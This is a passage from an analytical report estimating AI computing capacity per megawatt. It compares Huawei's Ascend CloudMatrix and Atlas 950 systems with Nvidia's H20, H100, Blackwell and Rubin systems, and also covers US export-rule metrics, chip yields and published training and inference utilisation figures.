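To match CloudMatrix's BF16 performance per watt, an Atlas 950 cabinet could draw no more than 58 kilowatts. Huawei's Atlas 350, a plug-in card with one 950PR chip, draws just under 600 watts, according to Lockwood's online notes on the Ascend series. Multiplying 600 watts by the cabinet's 64 chips and by 1.74, Epoch AI's ratio of system power to chip power, gives a rough estimate of 67 kilowatts. At that power, the factor is 0.47, which is 13 percent below CloudMatrix. The estimate probably overstates the Atlas 950's efficiency, because the card uses a slower grade of the chip with slower memory.

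Counting the network's power makes the comparison worse for the Atlas 950. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a Huawei keynote, describes a full system with 8,192 chips in 128 compute cabinets and another 32 cabinets for communications. At 64 chips each, the compute cabinets hold all the chips, so the figure of 100 kilowatts per compute cabinet excludes the communications cabinets. SemiAnalysis's figure for CloudMatrix includes its four switch racks. Huawei has not published the power of a communications cabinet. If each drew 40 kilowatts, they would add 10 kilowatts per compute cabinet, and the BF16 factor would fall to 0.28. The product page now offers only 64-chip and 1,024-chip versions, which may need less communications equipment.

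A better grade of chip would not close the gap. Huawei sells the 950DT in three grades, with 36, 32 or 28 working cores for matrix arithmetic, and the cabinet's peak rates match the 32-core grade. Filling the cabinet with the 36-core grade at no extra power would raise the BF16 factor to 0.35. The Atlas 650E, whose rates match the 28-core grade, reaches only 0.23 in BF16 and 0.44 in FP8 at its maximum power. The finding therefore holds for BF16, but the size of the drop is uncertain. It is 42 percent on the published figures, and perhaps as little as 13 percent if the cabinet draws much less than 100 kilowatts.

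### Whole numbers and floating-point numbers

Huawei designed the 950 for 8-bit and 4-bit formats rather than BF16. The chip has circuits for FP8 and FP4, which the 910C lacks, and for HiF8, an 8-bit Huawei format that Xu describes as almost as precise as 16-bit numbers.

The 910C has to use INT8 for 8-bit work, and CloudMatrix delivers 1.07 exaFLOP/s per megawatt in that format. This rate is directly comparable with the 950's FP8 rate as a count of multiplications and additions, but the two formats are not always interchangeable. INT8 represents 256 evenly spaced whole numbers, so its largest value is only 127 times its smallest value above zero. FP8 uses some of its bits for an exponent, which places many values near zero and few far from it. In one common version, the positive values run from about 0.002 to 448, a ratio of more than 200,000.

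A finished model's parameters are fixed, so engineers can choose a scale for each group of them that fits INT8's narrow range. During training, the numbers keep changing and vary far more in size, so in INT8 small values round to zero and large ones are capped at the maximum. Training that would otherwise use FP8 therefore has to use BF16 on the 910C.

| Basis of comparison, per megawatt | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 cabinet | Atlas ÷ CloudMatrix |
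|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, exaFLOP/s | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 8-bit, where INT8 will do, exaFLOP/s | 1.07 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 8-bit, where the work needs FP8, exaFLOP/s | 0.54 (in BF16) | 0.59 | 1.10 |
| 4-bit, exaFLOP/s | 1.07 (in INT8) | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 2,200 | 2,560 | 1.16 |
| Memory capacity, TB | 88 | 61 | 0.70 |

The second row assumes that the 950DT runs INT8 as fast as FP8, which Lockwood reports for the 950PR. On that assumption, the older system does 1.8 times as much arithmetic per watt for a model that runs in INT8. The Atlas 950 leads in arithmetic per watt only where its new formats replace slower ones, and by at most 10 percent. Its memory bandwidth per megawatt is 16 percent higher, which helps when a model generates answers.

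A megawatt of CloudMatrix systems supplies about 540 H100-equivalents, while a megawatt of Atlas 950 cabinets supplies about 297. An analyst who applied the CloudMatrix figure to a building full of 950DTs would overestimate its capacity by 80 percent. A megawatt of IT power runs 688 actual H100s, so Nvidia's 2022 chip is still 2.3 times as efficient as Huawei's newest system on peak 8-bit arithmetic.

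### Smaller dies and scarce memory

The 950's BF16 rate per chip is 38 percent lower than the 910C's, an unusual drop for a newer chip. The likely reason, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's roadmap, is that the 950 has 40 percent less logic die area. It has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of about 665.

Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because it could no longer count on TSMC to make them. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so in the simplest model the share of working dies is

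yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At that defect density, 18 percent of 665-millimetre dies would work, and 35 percent of 400-millimetre ones. The smaller die also fits about 1.7 times as often on a wafer, so each wafer would yield more than three times as many good dies. SMIC's real defect rate is not public, and Huawei can rescue some flawed dies by switching off bad cores, which would explain the 32-core and 28-core grades.

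This explains why each chip does less, but not why it needs as much system power as before. Huawei probably put some of that power into moving data. The 950 has 2.5 times the 910C's interconnect bandwidth and 25 percent more memory bandwidth. Every chip also needs its network links and share of the cabinet, however little arithmetic it does. Ordinary processors are a less likely cause, because the Atlas 950 has one for every four AI chips, compared with one for every two in CloudMatrix. SMIC's process may also be less efficient than TSMC's. Nobody outside Huawei seems to have measured these effects, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

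Memory supply also shaped the design. At the start of 2026, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, could not supply enough HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips, but it made plenty of LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory its own low-cost HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes per second from it, half the 910C's rate. Slow memory reduces performance least when a chip is processing prompts, so Huawei can use it in the 950PR and save its HBM for the 950DT. Huawei announced the 950DT with 144 gigabytes of memory, but the chips in the cabinet have 96. Epoch AI attributes the reduction to shorter memory stacks, which CXMT is better able to make.

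The shortage also determines which chips fill Huawei's data centres. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, about 750,000 are 950PRs, 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled memory, and 320,000 are 950DTs. The split is uncertain, but no single factor can convert megawatts to computing capacity across such a mix of chips.

### Blackwell Ultra and Rubin

Nvidia has released two generations since the GB200. Blackwell Ultra, sold as the GB300 NVL72, mainly improved 4-bit arithmetic (FP4). Epoch AI puts its chip at 13.5 petaFLOP/s in FP4, compared with 2 for the Ascend 950. The evidence on its rack power is thin. A Korean blog post, valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 5*, gives 120 to 140 kilowatts for both the GB200 and the GB300.

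The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production and also has 72 chips in one rack. Nvidia's documentation for data centre operators lists the rack's thermal design power as 227 kilowatts at its highest setting, MaxP. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes its cooling for the same figure. Earlier reports of about 190 and 230 kilowatts all came from one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo, according to Spheron, a cloud company. Nvidia warns that thermal design power does not predict what a workload will draw. Operators can also cap the chips at a more efficient setting, and Nvidia promotes site-wide power management that fits up to 40 percent more chips into the same supply. The conversion factor for a Rubin building will therefore depend partly on how its owner runs it.

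Nvidia first announced the rack at 1.2 exaFLOP/s in FP8 and 3.6 exaFLOP/s in FP4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster*. The table uses Epoch AI's lower FP4 rate of 35 petaFLOP/s per chip, or 2.5 exaFLOP/s per rack, because it is about twice the FP8 rate, as expected when the number of bits is halved.

| System | Power, kW | FP8, exaFLOP/s per megawatt | FP4, exaFLOP/s per megawatt | FP4 relative to Atlas 950 |
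|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 cabinet | 100 | 0.59 | 1.14 | 1 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 145 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 120–140 | – | 6.9–8.1 | 6.1–7.1 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 227 | 5.3 | 11.1 | 9.7 |

The four power figures cover slightly different equipment, since only the GB200's includes equipment outside the rack. Supermicro fits 16 Rubin racks into a 5-megawatt envelope, or about 313 kilowatts per rack including surrounding equipment, which would lower Rubin's FP8 factor to 3.8. Huawei's cabinets need outside equipment too, so Rubin's lead of nine or ten times over the Atlas 950 should stay roughly the same if that equipment were counted for both.

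On peak arithmetic, Rubin is about twice as efficient as the GB200. Epoch AI also cites an Nvidia claim of 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt, but that figure measures output tokens (the pieces of text a model generates) per second per megawatt. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, trace it to tests by the cloud company CoreWeave, which ran DeepSeek-R1 on a pre-production Rubin rack with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request.

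The multiple depends heavily on how fast each user receives the answer. A chip that serves many users at once reads the model's parameters from memory once for all of them, and at higher speeds it has to serve fewer users, so each reading yields less text. Ibarra and colleagues compared CoreWeave's results with their own July 2026 measurements of the GB300. Up to 100 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced about twice as much text per megawatt. At 200 the ratio was about four. It reached 5.4 at 300 tokens per second, where the GB300 was close to the limit of what it could do at all. (Their introduction names the GB200 as the baseline for 5.4, but by their own account that system cannot reach 300.)

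Other comparisons give different multiples. CoreWeave advertises ten times Blackwell's tokens per megawatt, measured against a GB200 running 2025 software, and NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims a thirtyfold gain for AI agents writing code. Customers who do that work may see these gains, but the multiples are no use for converting megawatts into computing capacity. Multiplying the GB200's FP8 factor by 5.4, for example, would give 13.4 exaFLOP/s per megawatt, two and a half times Rubin's actual peak.

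### Huawei's plans to 2030

In September 2025 Xu promised a new Ascend generation every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. The 960 was due at the end of 2027 with 2 petaFLOP/s in FP8, and the 970 was due a year later with 4. At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought the 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR to the third, according to Lockwood, and kept the 970 for 2028 and a 980 for 2029. It also launched the Atlas 960E, a system of up to 4,096 chips with a peak of 8 exaFLOP/s in FP8.

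Doubling the computing per chip can raise computing per megawatt by much less. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same process as the 950, and the 970 on one that is only about 20 percent denser. Most of the gain would therefore have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and twice the silicon at the same speed needs about twice the power. Computing per megawatt would still improve, because the power used by the rest of the system would be spread over more computing. If 600 of the Atlas 950's 1,560 watts per chip go to the chip itself and the other 960 stay constant, a chip with twice the silicon would need 2,160 watts of system power. The FP8 factor would rise from 0.59 to about 0.85, which is less than a sixth of Rubin's. Holding the 960 watts constant is a generous assumption, since Huawei also plans to double the memory bandwidth.

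The Atlas 960E should save some power on its network, though Huawei has not said how much. It replaces 48,000 optical modules with 5,500 larger units mounted closer to the chips, which shortens the distance signals travel as electricity before they are converted to light. At the 6.5 watts estimated for each of CloudMatrix's modules, 48,000 would draw 76 watts per chip, about 5 percent of the Atlas 950's system power. Faster modules probably draw more, but savings on optics alone cannot greatly change the system's computing capacity per megawatt.

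Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, with the gap in peak FP4 per chip growing from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. The 17.5 figure is for Nvidia's Rubin against Huawei's 950, and Epoch AI's schedule still has the 960 system arriving at the end of 2027. If the 960DT ships early in 2027 with the planned 4 petaFLOP/s, the gap will be just under 9 times. Huawei would still have to make the chip in quantity. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company shelved the rollout because Chinese customers want more of its current chips than it can produce. In 2028 Nvidia's next architecture, Feynman, should move to a much denser TSMC process and stack layers of logic.

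Huawei is also working on stacking, under the name LogicFolding. Splitting a circuit between two layers replaces some long wires across the die with short vertical ones, so signals arrive sooner. For its first stacked phone chip, Huawei reports 41 percent less power at equal performance, with the clock slowed from 2.75 to 2.5 gigahertz and the voltage cut from 1.1 to 0.9 volts. Switching power is proportional to the clock frequency and to the square of the voltage, so those two cuts alone would save about 39 percent. Almost all of the saving therefore seems to come from the lower clock frequency and voltage, which stacking made possible without a loss of performance.

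A similar saving in an Ascend chip would noticeably raise compute per megawatt, but Huawei does not plan a stacked Ascend until the 990 in 2030. Stacked AI chips are harder to cool than stacked phone chips, because heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one, and an AI chip draws hundreds of watts while a phone chip draws perhaps 10. Yield would also be low. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, only about 1 percent of stacks made from two 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei hopes that by 2031 stacking will give it the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process. Epoch AI expects that such a chip would still use more power than one made on a real 1.4-nanometre process, because it would use older 5-nanometre transistors.

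## Nvidia's H20, a chip slowed down for export to China

The H20 does only about a quarter as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as the H100, though both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. Older manufacturing, which explains part of the low compute per megawatt of Huawei's systems, does not explain this gap. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just under the limits in the 2023 US export rules, which cover a chip's speed but not its power use.

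### How the US rule measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out both of the rule's measures in full:

total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which datasheets count as two operations, hence the factor of 2. The exporter adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip, ignores sparsity and uses the number format with the highest score. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so most chips score about the same in every format. For example, a chip reaches 4,800 points with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600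 trillion at 8 bits.

The die area includes only logic dies with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which all recent processes use, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an old process. The density test exists because a limit on TPP alone would let a manufacturer replace one fast chip with several small ones.

| TPP | Performance density | Export of a data-centre chip to China |
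|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Needs a licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Needs a licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Needs a licence or a notification to the agency |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Needs a licence or a notification to the agency |

The H20 performs 148 trillion BF16 operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 148 × 16, or 2,368, just 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists its performance density as 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100. The article gives the unit as "TFLOPs/die", but the numbers are TPP per square millimetre. Dividing each chip's TPP by its density gives a die of about 816 square millimetres for both, so the H20 uses as much silicon as the H100 but has 15 percent of its TPP.

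Neither formula includes power, but the density test still rules out the most efficient way to make a slow chip. At the H100's density and efficiency, a chip as fast as the H20 would need 122 square millimetres and about 105 watts. Its density would be 19.4, so it would need a licence. Chips below 1,600 points face no density test, so a manufacturer could make them small and efficient. But a buyer would need about ten of them to match one H100, each with its own network link and share of a server.

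### Less arithmetic per watt, more memory bandwidth

| | H20 | H100 | H20 ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, teraFLOP/s | 148 | 989 | 0.15 |
| 8-bit, trillion operations per second | 296 | 1,979 | 0.15 |
| Memory capacity, GB | 96 | 80 | 1.2 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 4.0 | 3.35 | 1.2 |
| Rated power of the chip, W | 400 | 700 | 0.57 |
| BF16, exaFLOP/s per megawatt, chip alone | 0.37 | 1.41 | 0.26 |
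| Memory bandwidth, TB/s per megawatt, chip alone | 10,000 | 4,790 | 2.1 |

The H100 does 3.8 times as much arithmetic per watt as the H20, but the H20 reads 2.1 times as much data from memory per watt. The arithmetic rates exclude sparsity, so the H100's rates are half those on Nvidia's datasheet.

Nvidia cut the H20's power by 43 percent and its matrix arithmetic by 85 percent. Nvidia never published the number of cores, but Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* infers a 41 percent cut from a benchmark result. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which AI uses much less, fell only from 67 to 44 teraFLOP/s. The missing cores explain only part of the loss in matrix arithmetic, so Nvidia must also have slowed the matrix units in the remaining cores. The rest of the chip, including the memory and the links to other chips, still needs power.

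Nvidia could keep the H20's memory and links fast because the 2023 thresholds do not cover them. The H20's link speed is 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H100's. The later control on high-bandwidth memory exempts memory that shares a package with a processor, so it did not affect the H20 either.

The H20's power rating is less certain than its speed. Wccftech and TweakTown give 400 watts, but arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, an online table of chip specifications, appears to list 500. At 500 watts, the H100's lead in arithmetic per watt would grow to a factor of 4.8, and the H20's lead in bandwidth per watt would shrink to a factor of 1.7.

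Counting the rest of the IT equipment has a similar effect. Each H100 needs about 754 watts for equipment other than the chip. The H20 sits in the same kind of eight-chip server, so it probably needs nearly as much, though its fans have less heat to remove. With 754 watts added to both chips, the H20 delivers 0.13 exaFLOP/s in BF16 per megawatt of IT power, compared with 0.68 for the H100. Per megawatt, the H100 then has 5.3 times the H20's arithmetic throughput, while the H20 has 1.5 times the H100's bandwidth.

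On this basis, the 100-megawatt building from the worked example, which holds about 49,100 H100s, could hold about 61,900 H20s. The H20s would have the combined computing speed of only 9,300 H100s, but 50 percent more total memory bandwidth than the 49,100 H100s.

### Why training and text generation need different factors

Any step of a computation is limited either by the chip's arithmetic or by how fast data arrives from memory. The highest rate a chip can reach is therefore

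operations per second = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Training performs so many operations per byte read from memory that the chip's peak arithmetic rate limits its speed. When answering, a model generates one token at a time for each user. Each BF16 parameter is two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition per user, so the number of operations per byte equals the number of users served at once. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at 37 users and the H100 at about 295.

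A model with 30 billion parameters in an 8-bit format takes up 30 gigabytes. The H20 needs 7.5 milliseconds to read all the parameters, and the H100 needs 9. The table assumes that both chips work perfectly and draw their full rated power.

| Users served at once | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second | H20, joules per token | H100, joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 112 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
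| 32 | 4,270 | 3,570 | 0.094 | 0.196 |
| 77 | 4,930 | 8,600 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 256 | 4,930 | 28,600 | 0.081 | 0.024 |

For up to 37 users, the H20 uses less than half as much energy per token as the H100. The two chips use the same amount at 77 users. At 256 users, the H100 uses less than a third as much as the H20 and delivers 112 tokens per second to each user, compared with 19 for the H20.

These numbers make two simplifications, with opposite effects. They leave out the time the chip spends reading each user's earlier text from memory, which can't be shared between users, so long conversations favour the H20 more than the numbers show. They also assume that an H100 always draws its full 700 watts. It draws less while waiting for data, so the upper rows make it look worse than it would be in practice.

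Nvidia's H200 supports the point about memory. It has the same arithmetic speed and power rating as the H100 but 43 percent more memory bandwidth, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* reports that it generates text significantly faster when memory is the limit.

A building full of H20s therefore has a low conversion factor for training and a high one for text generation, relative to the H100. The H20's peak rate is a suitable measure for training but would badly understate how many users the building could serve. It may slightly understate training capacity as well. The H20 has so little arithmetic capacity relative to its memory that its matrix units are rarely idle for lack of data, and its utilisation could be higher than the H100's. If the H20 reached 50 percent of its peak in training and the H100 reached 40 percent, the H100's advantage per chip-watt would fall from 3.8 times to 3.1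 times.

### Do Chinese chips need more power than the H20?

In a CloudMatrix system, Huawei's 910C delivers a peak of 0.54 exaFLOP/s per megawatt in BF16, about four times the H20's 0.13. This is also higher than the 0.37 that the H20 reaches when only the chip's own power is counted. The 910C's TPP of about 12,500 is more than five times that of the fastest data-centre chip Nvidia could sell to China without a licence in early 2025.

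Yet in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese chips needed 30 to 50 percent more power than the H20. Local governments were cutting the electricity bills of large data centres that used domestic chips, in part to offset the cost of this extra power. Both findings can be true because they measure different things. According to Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry*, which retells the report, the figure compares the electricity needed to produce the same number of tokens. Harici wrongly defines a token as "a unit of computing power", which makes the figure look like a comparison of the electricity needed for the same amount of arithmetic.

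Wccftech's *China is actually subsidizing electricity to cover up the power efficiency* changes the meaning further by calling Chinese chips 30 to 50 percent "less power efficient". A chip that is 30 to 50 percent less efficient needs 43 to 100 percent more electricity for the same work. The original claim was that Chinese chips use 30 to 50 percent more electricity, which would make them only 23 to 33 percent less efficient.

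Memory bandwidth can account for a difference of that size. A megawatt of CloudMatrix systems can read about 2,200 terabytes per second from memory. A megawatt of H20s, including their servers and networks, can read about 3,470 if each chip draws 400 watts and 3,190 if each draws 500. When memory bandwidth alone limits speed, the 910C should therefore need 45 to 58 percent more electricity per token.

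Serving a user also involves processing the prompt, which depends on arithmetic, and the 910C should need only about a quarter of the H20's electricity for this step. If an H20 spends a tenth of its energy on prompts, the 910C's extra electricity use falls to between 33 and 45 percent overall, well within the reported range. If prompts take around 40 percent of the H20's energy, the two chips need about the same amount. Work with long prompts and short answers could therefore favour Huawei's chip.

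This calculation shows that both findings can be true, but it does not confirm the 30 to 50 percent figure. That figure comes from unnamed experts and refers to "the current generation of Chinese chips", which may not mean the 910C. The retellings also leave out the model, the number of users and which equipment the experts included when counting power. Without those details, an analyst can't turn the figure into a conversion factor, least of all one for estimating how much training a Chinese data centre can do.

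### Nvidia's legal sales to China, 2022 to 2026

The efficiency of the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally import has fallen and risen as export rules have changed. The table counts only the chip's own power and assumes that the A800 and H800 matched the A100 and H100 in everything except their links.

| Chip | Position under US rules | BF16, exaFLOP/s per megawatt | Memory bandwidth, TB/s per megawatt |
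|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Legal without a licence until 23 October 2023 | 0.78 | 5,000 |
| H800 | Legal without a licence until 23 October 2023 | 1.41 | 4,790 |
| L20 | Designed for the 2023 rule | 0.43 | 3,140 |
| H20 | Designed for the 2023 rule; blocked from April to July 2025 | 0.37 | 10,000 |
| H200 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 | 1.41 | 6,860 |

The first controls on these chips took effect on 21 October 2022, according to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Nvidia complied with the A800, a version of the A100 with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The revised rule took general effect on 17 November 2023, but the US government told Nvidia on 23 October that the new licence requirement already applied to the A800 and H800, according to the company's securities filing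 the next day.

Nvidia then offered the H20 along with smaller chips, including the L20. Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations* links the L20's design to the 4,800-point threshold, but the chip scores only about 1,910. The density limit of 3.2 more likely constrained the design, because the L20, with a die of roughly 609 square millimetres, has a density of about 3.1. The L20 is slower than the H20 but does slightly more arithmetic per watt.

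In April 2025 the US government halted H20 exports, and three months later it told Nvidia it could resume them, as Becher (2025) recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases, partly on energy-efficiency grounds, and in September it banned certain Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025).

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule put this into effect for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. By limiting memory bandwidth as well as processing performance,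 the rule closes the gap that let the H20 keep so much bandwidth. It sets no limit on power. Exporters report a chip's peak power, but the testing laboratory does not have to confirm it.

The new limits also allow chips more efficient than the H200. AMD's MI300X performs 1,307 teraFLOP/s in BF16 at 750 watts, according to Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*, an unofficial table. That is 1.74 exaFLOP/s per megawatt, 23 percent more than the H200. The MI300X's TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit.

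Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026 a senior US official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China began approving deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Each company's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, but did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. As of early December, the January rule still allowed exporters to apply for licences, so the H200 remained legal to sell with approval.

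## Training and running models on Huawei chips

At peak BF16 rates, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 does 2.3 times as much computing per megawatt as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. The gap is wider in practice if real workloads reach a smaller share of the peak on Huawei's Ascend chips than on Nvidia's. Huawei has published respectable utilisation figures, but other developers have had mixed experiences with its chips.

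### Huawei's training results

For training, engineers usually measure utilisation as model FLOPs utilisation. They estimate how many operations the model requires, about six per parameter for each token of training text, and divide that by the number the chips could have done at their peak rate in the same time. Operations that the chips repeat to save memory count only once.

Huawei's Pangu Team has published two such figures. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a model with 135 billion parameters, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. The model is dense, which means that it uses every parameter for every token. The team split its layers among eight groups of chips that work like stations on an assembly line. At the start and end of each training step, some stations have nothing to do. With p stations and n batches of text, the idle share is

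idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

With 8 stations and 16 batches, the idle share is 7 ÷ 23, or 30 percent. The team then had each batch pass through every station six times, doing a smaller piece of work each time, which raises n to 96 and cuts the idle share to 6.8 percent. With the work also balanced between stations, utilisation reached about 43 percent. Further software changes, such as overlapping calculation with communication, raised it to just over 52 percent.

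*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) covers a harder case, a sparse model with 718 billion parameters. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them, and a chip whose expert receives more tokens delays the others. Utilisation was 18.9 percent on about 4,000 chips and rose to 30.0 percent on about 6,000 after the team reworked the software. The team also fitted the model to the hardware by simulating around 10,000 designs and choosing dimensions that divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that Ascend's matrix units process. A developer who brings an existing design to the same chips may get lower utilisation.

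Utilisation also depends on model size. *TurboGR* (2026), which covers recommendation models trained on Huawei's 910B, reports utilisation of 0.43 percent for a model with 170,000 parameters and 39 percent for one with 202 million.

Reported efficiency also depends on the peak speed used as the denominator. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) uses a peak of about 353 trillion operations per second on a system built from 910Cs. Huawei gives 752 trillion for a whole 910C, which has two dies, so the paper's figure is 6 percent below half of Huawei's. The lower denominator makes the same run look slightly more efficient.

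### Realised computing per megawatt

Few developers publish utilisation for their newest Nvidia clusters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is an exception, and gives 21 percent for pretraining in steady operation on Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip. Utilisation was 18 percent including the slow steps after each restart, and 13.7 percent in a later phase with longer texts. The utilisation formula uses the number of parameters activated per token, so the model is probably sparse, like Pangu Ultra MoE.

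The table multiplies these figures by the peak BF16 rates per megawatt of CloudMatrix 384 (0.54 exaFLOP/s) and the GB200 NVL72 (1.24 exaFLOP/s). The last row uses the 40 percent assumed in the earlier H100 example because well-tuned Nvidia clusters may do better than Beam's.

| System | Basis for utilisation | Utilisation | Realised BF16, exaFLOP/s per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | Pangu Ultra MoE before tuning | 18.9% | 0.10 |
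| CloudMatrix 384 | Pangu Ultra MoE after tuning | 30.0% | 0.16 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | Pangu Ultra, dense | 52% | 0.28 |
| GB200 NVL72 | Beam, including restart warm-up | 18% | 0.22 |
| GB200 NVL72 | Beam, steady operation | 21% | 0.26 |
| GB200 NVL72 | Assumed | 40% | 0.50 |

Realised computing is therefore 0.10 to 0.28 exaFLOP/s per megawatt for Huawei and 0.22 to 0.50 for Nvidia. The ranges overlap only because they mix dense and sparse models. Comparing the tuned sparse run on Ascend with Beam gives Nvidia an advantage of 1.4 to 1.6 times. If Nvidia's cluster reached 40 percent utilisation on a sparse model, the advantage would be 3.1 times. The peak ratio of 2.3 falls between these results, so the published figures give no strong reason to adjust it up or down.

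The calculation applies figures from one kind of hardware to another. The Pangu Ultra chips had 64 gigabytes of memory each, with eight chips to a server, so they were probably single-die 910Bs. The Pangu Ultra MoE team also simulated its designs for the 910B. CloudMatrix has faster links between chips, which should help sparse models. Beam used B300s, not GB200s. The table also assumes that every system draws its full rated power.

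### Serving DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix

Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 in INT8 on 256 Huawei chips in a CloudMatrix system, using 96 to read prompts and 160 to generate answers. They then divided each chip's tokens per second by its peak rate in teraFLOP/s. Their best-known figures are 4.45 tokens per second per teraFLOP/s for reading prompts and 1.29 for generating text. The 4.45 figure is a projection that assumes the load is spread perfectly evenly across the model's experts, and the measured figure was 3.76.

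R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so at two operations per parameter a token needs about 0.074 trillion operations. At 3.76 tokens per second per teraFLOP/s, the chips' utilisation is 3.76 × 0.074, or 28 percent of their peak. The table compares Huawei's results with published figures for SGLang, a popular open-source serving program, on H100s. The last column uses system power of 1,456 watts per 910C and 1,454 per H100.

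| Task | Chip | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per teraFLOP/s | Utilisation | Million tokens per second per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts, measured | 910C | 5,655 | 3.76 | 28% | 3.9 |
| Reading prompts, measured | H100 | 6,288 | 3.18 | 24% | 4.3 |
| Reading prompts, projected | 910C | 6,688 | 4.45 | 33% | 4.6 |
| Reading prompts, projected | H100 | 7,417 | 3.75 | 28% | 5.1 |
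| Generating text | 910C | 1,943 | 1.29 | 10% | 1.3 |
| Generating text | H100 | 2,172 | 1.10 | 8% | 1.5 |

The H100 has 1.3 times the 910C's peak 8-bit computing capacity per megawatt, but it processes only 11 or 12 percent more tokens per megawatt because the 910C uses a larger share of its peak capacity in every comparison.

Both text-generation results assume that the model correctly guesses one extra token ahead 70 percent of the time. Huawei's result also depends on allowing about 50 milliseconds per token. When Zuo and colleagues lowered the limit to 15 milliseconds, output fell to 538 tokens per second per chip, just over a quarter of that result.

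DeepSeek's tests were less favourable. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C delivered 60 percent of the H100's performance at inference (running a finished model), and that hand-tuned code could improve this. Since the two chips need almost the same system power, the 910C's performance per megawatt would also be 60 percent of the H100's, compared with the roughly 90 percent implied by Huawei's results. Huawei was testing heavily tuned software on its own flagship system, so 90 percent is probably close to the best a customer could have expected from the 910C in mid-2025.

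### DeepSeek's R2 and Huawei's software

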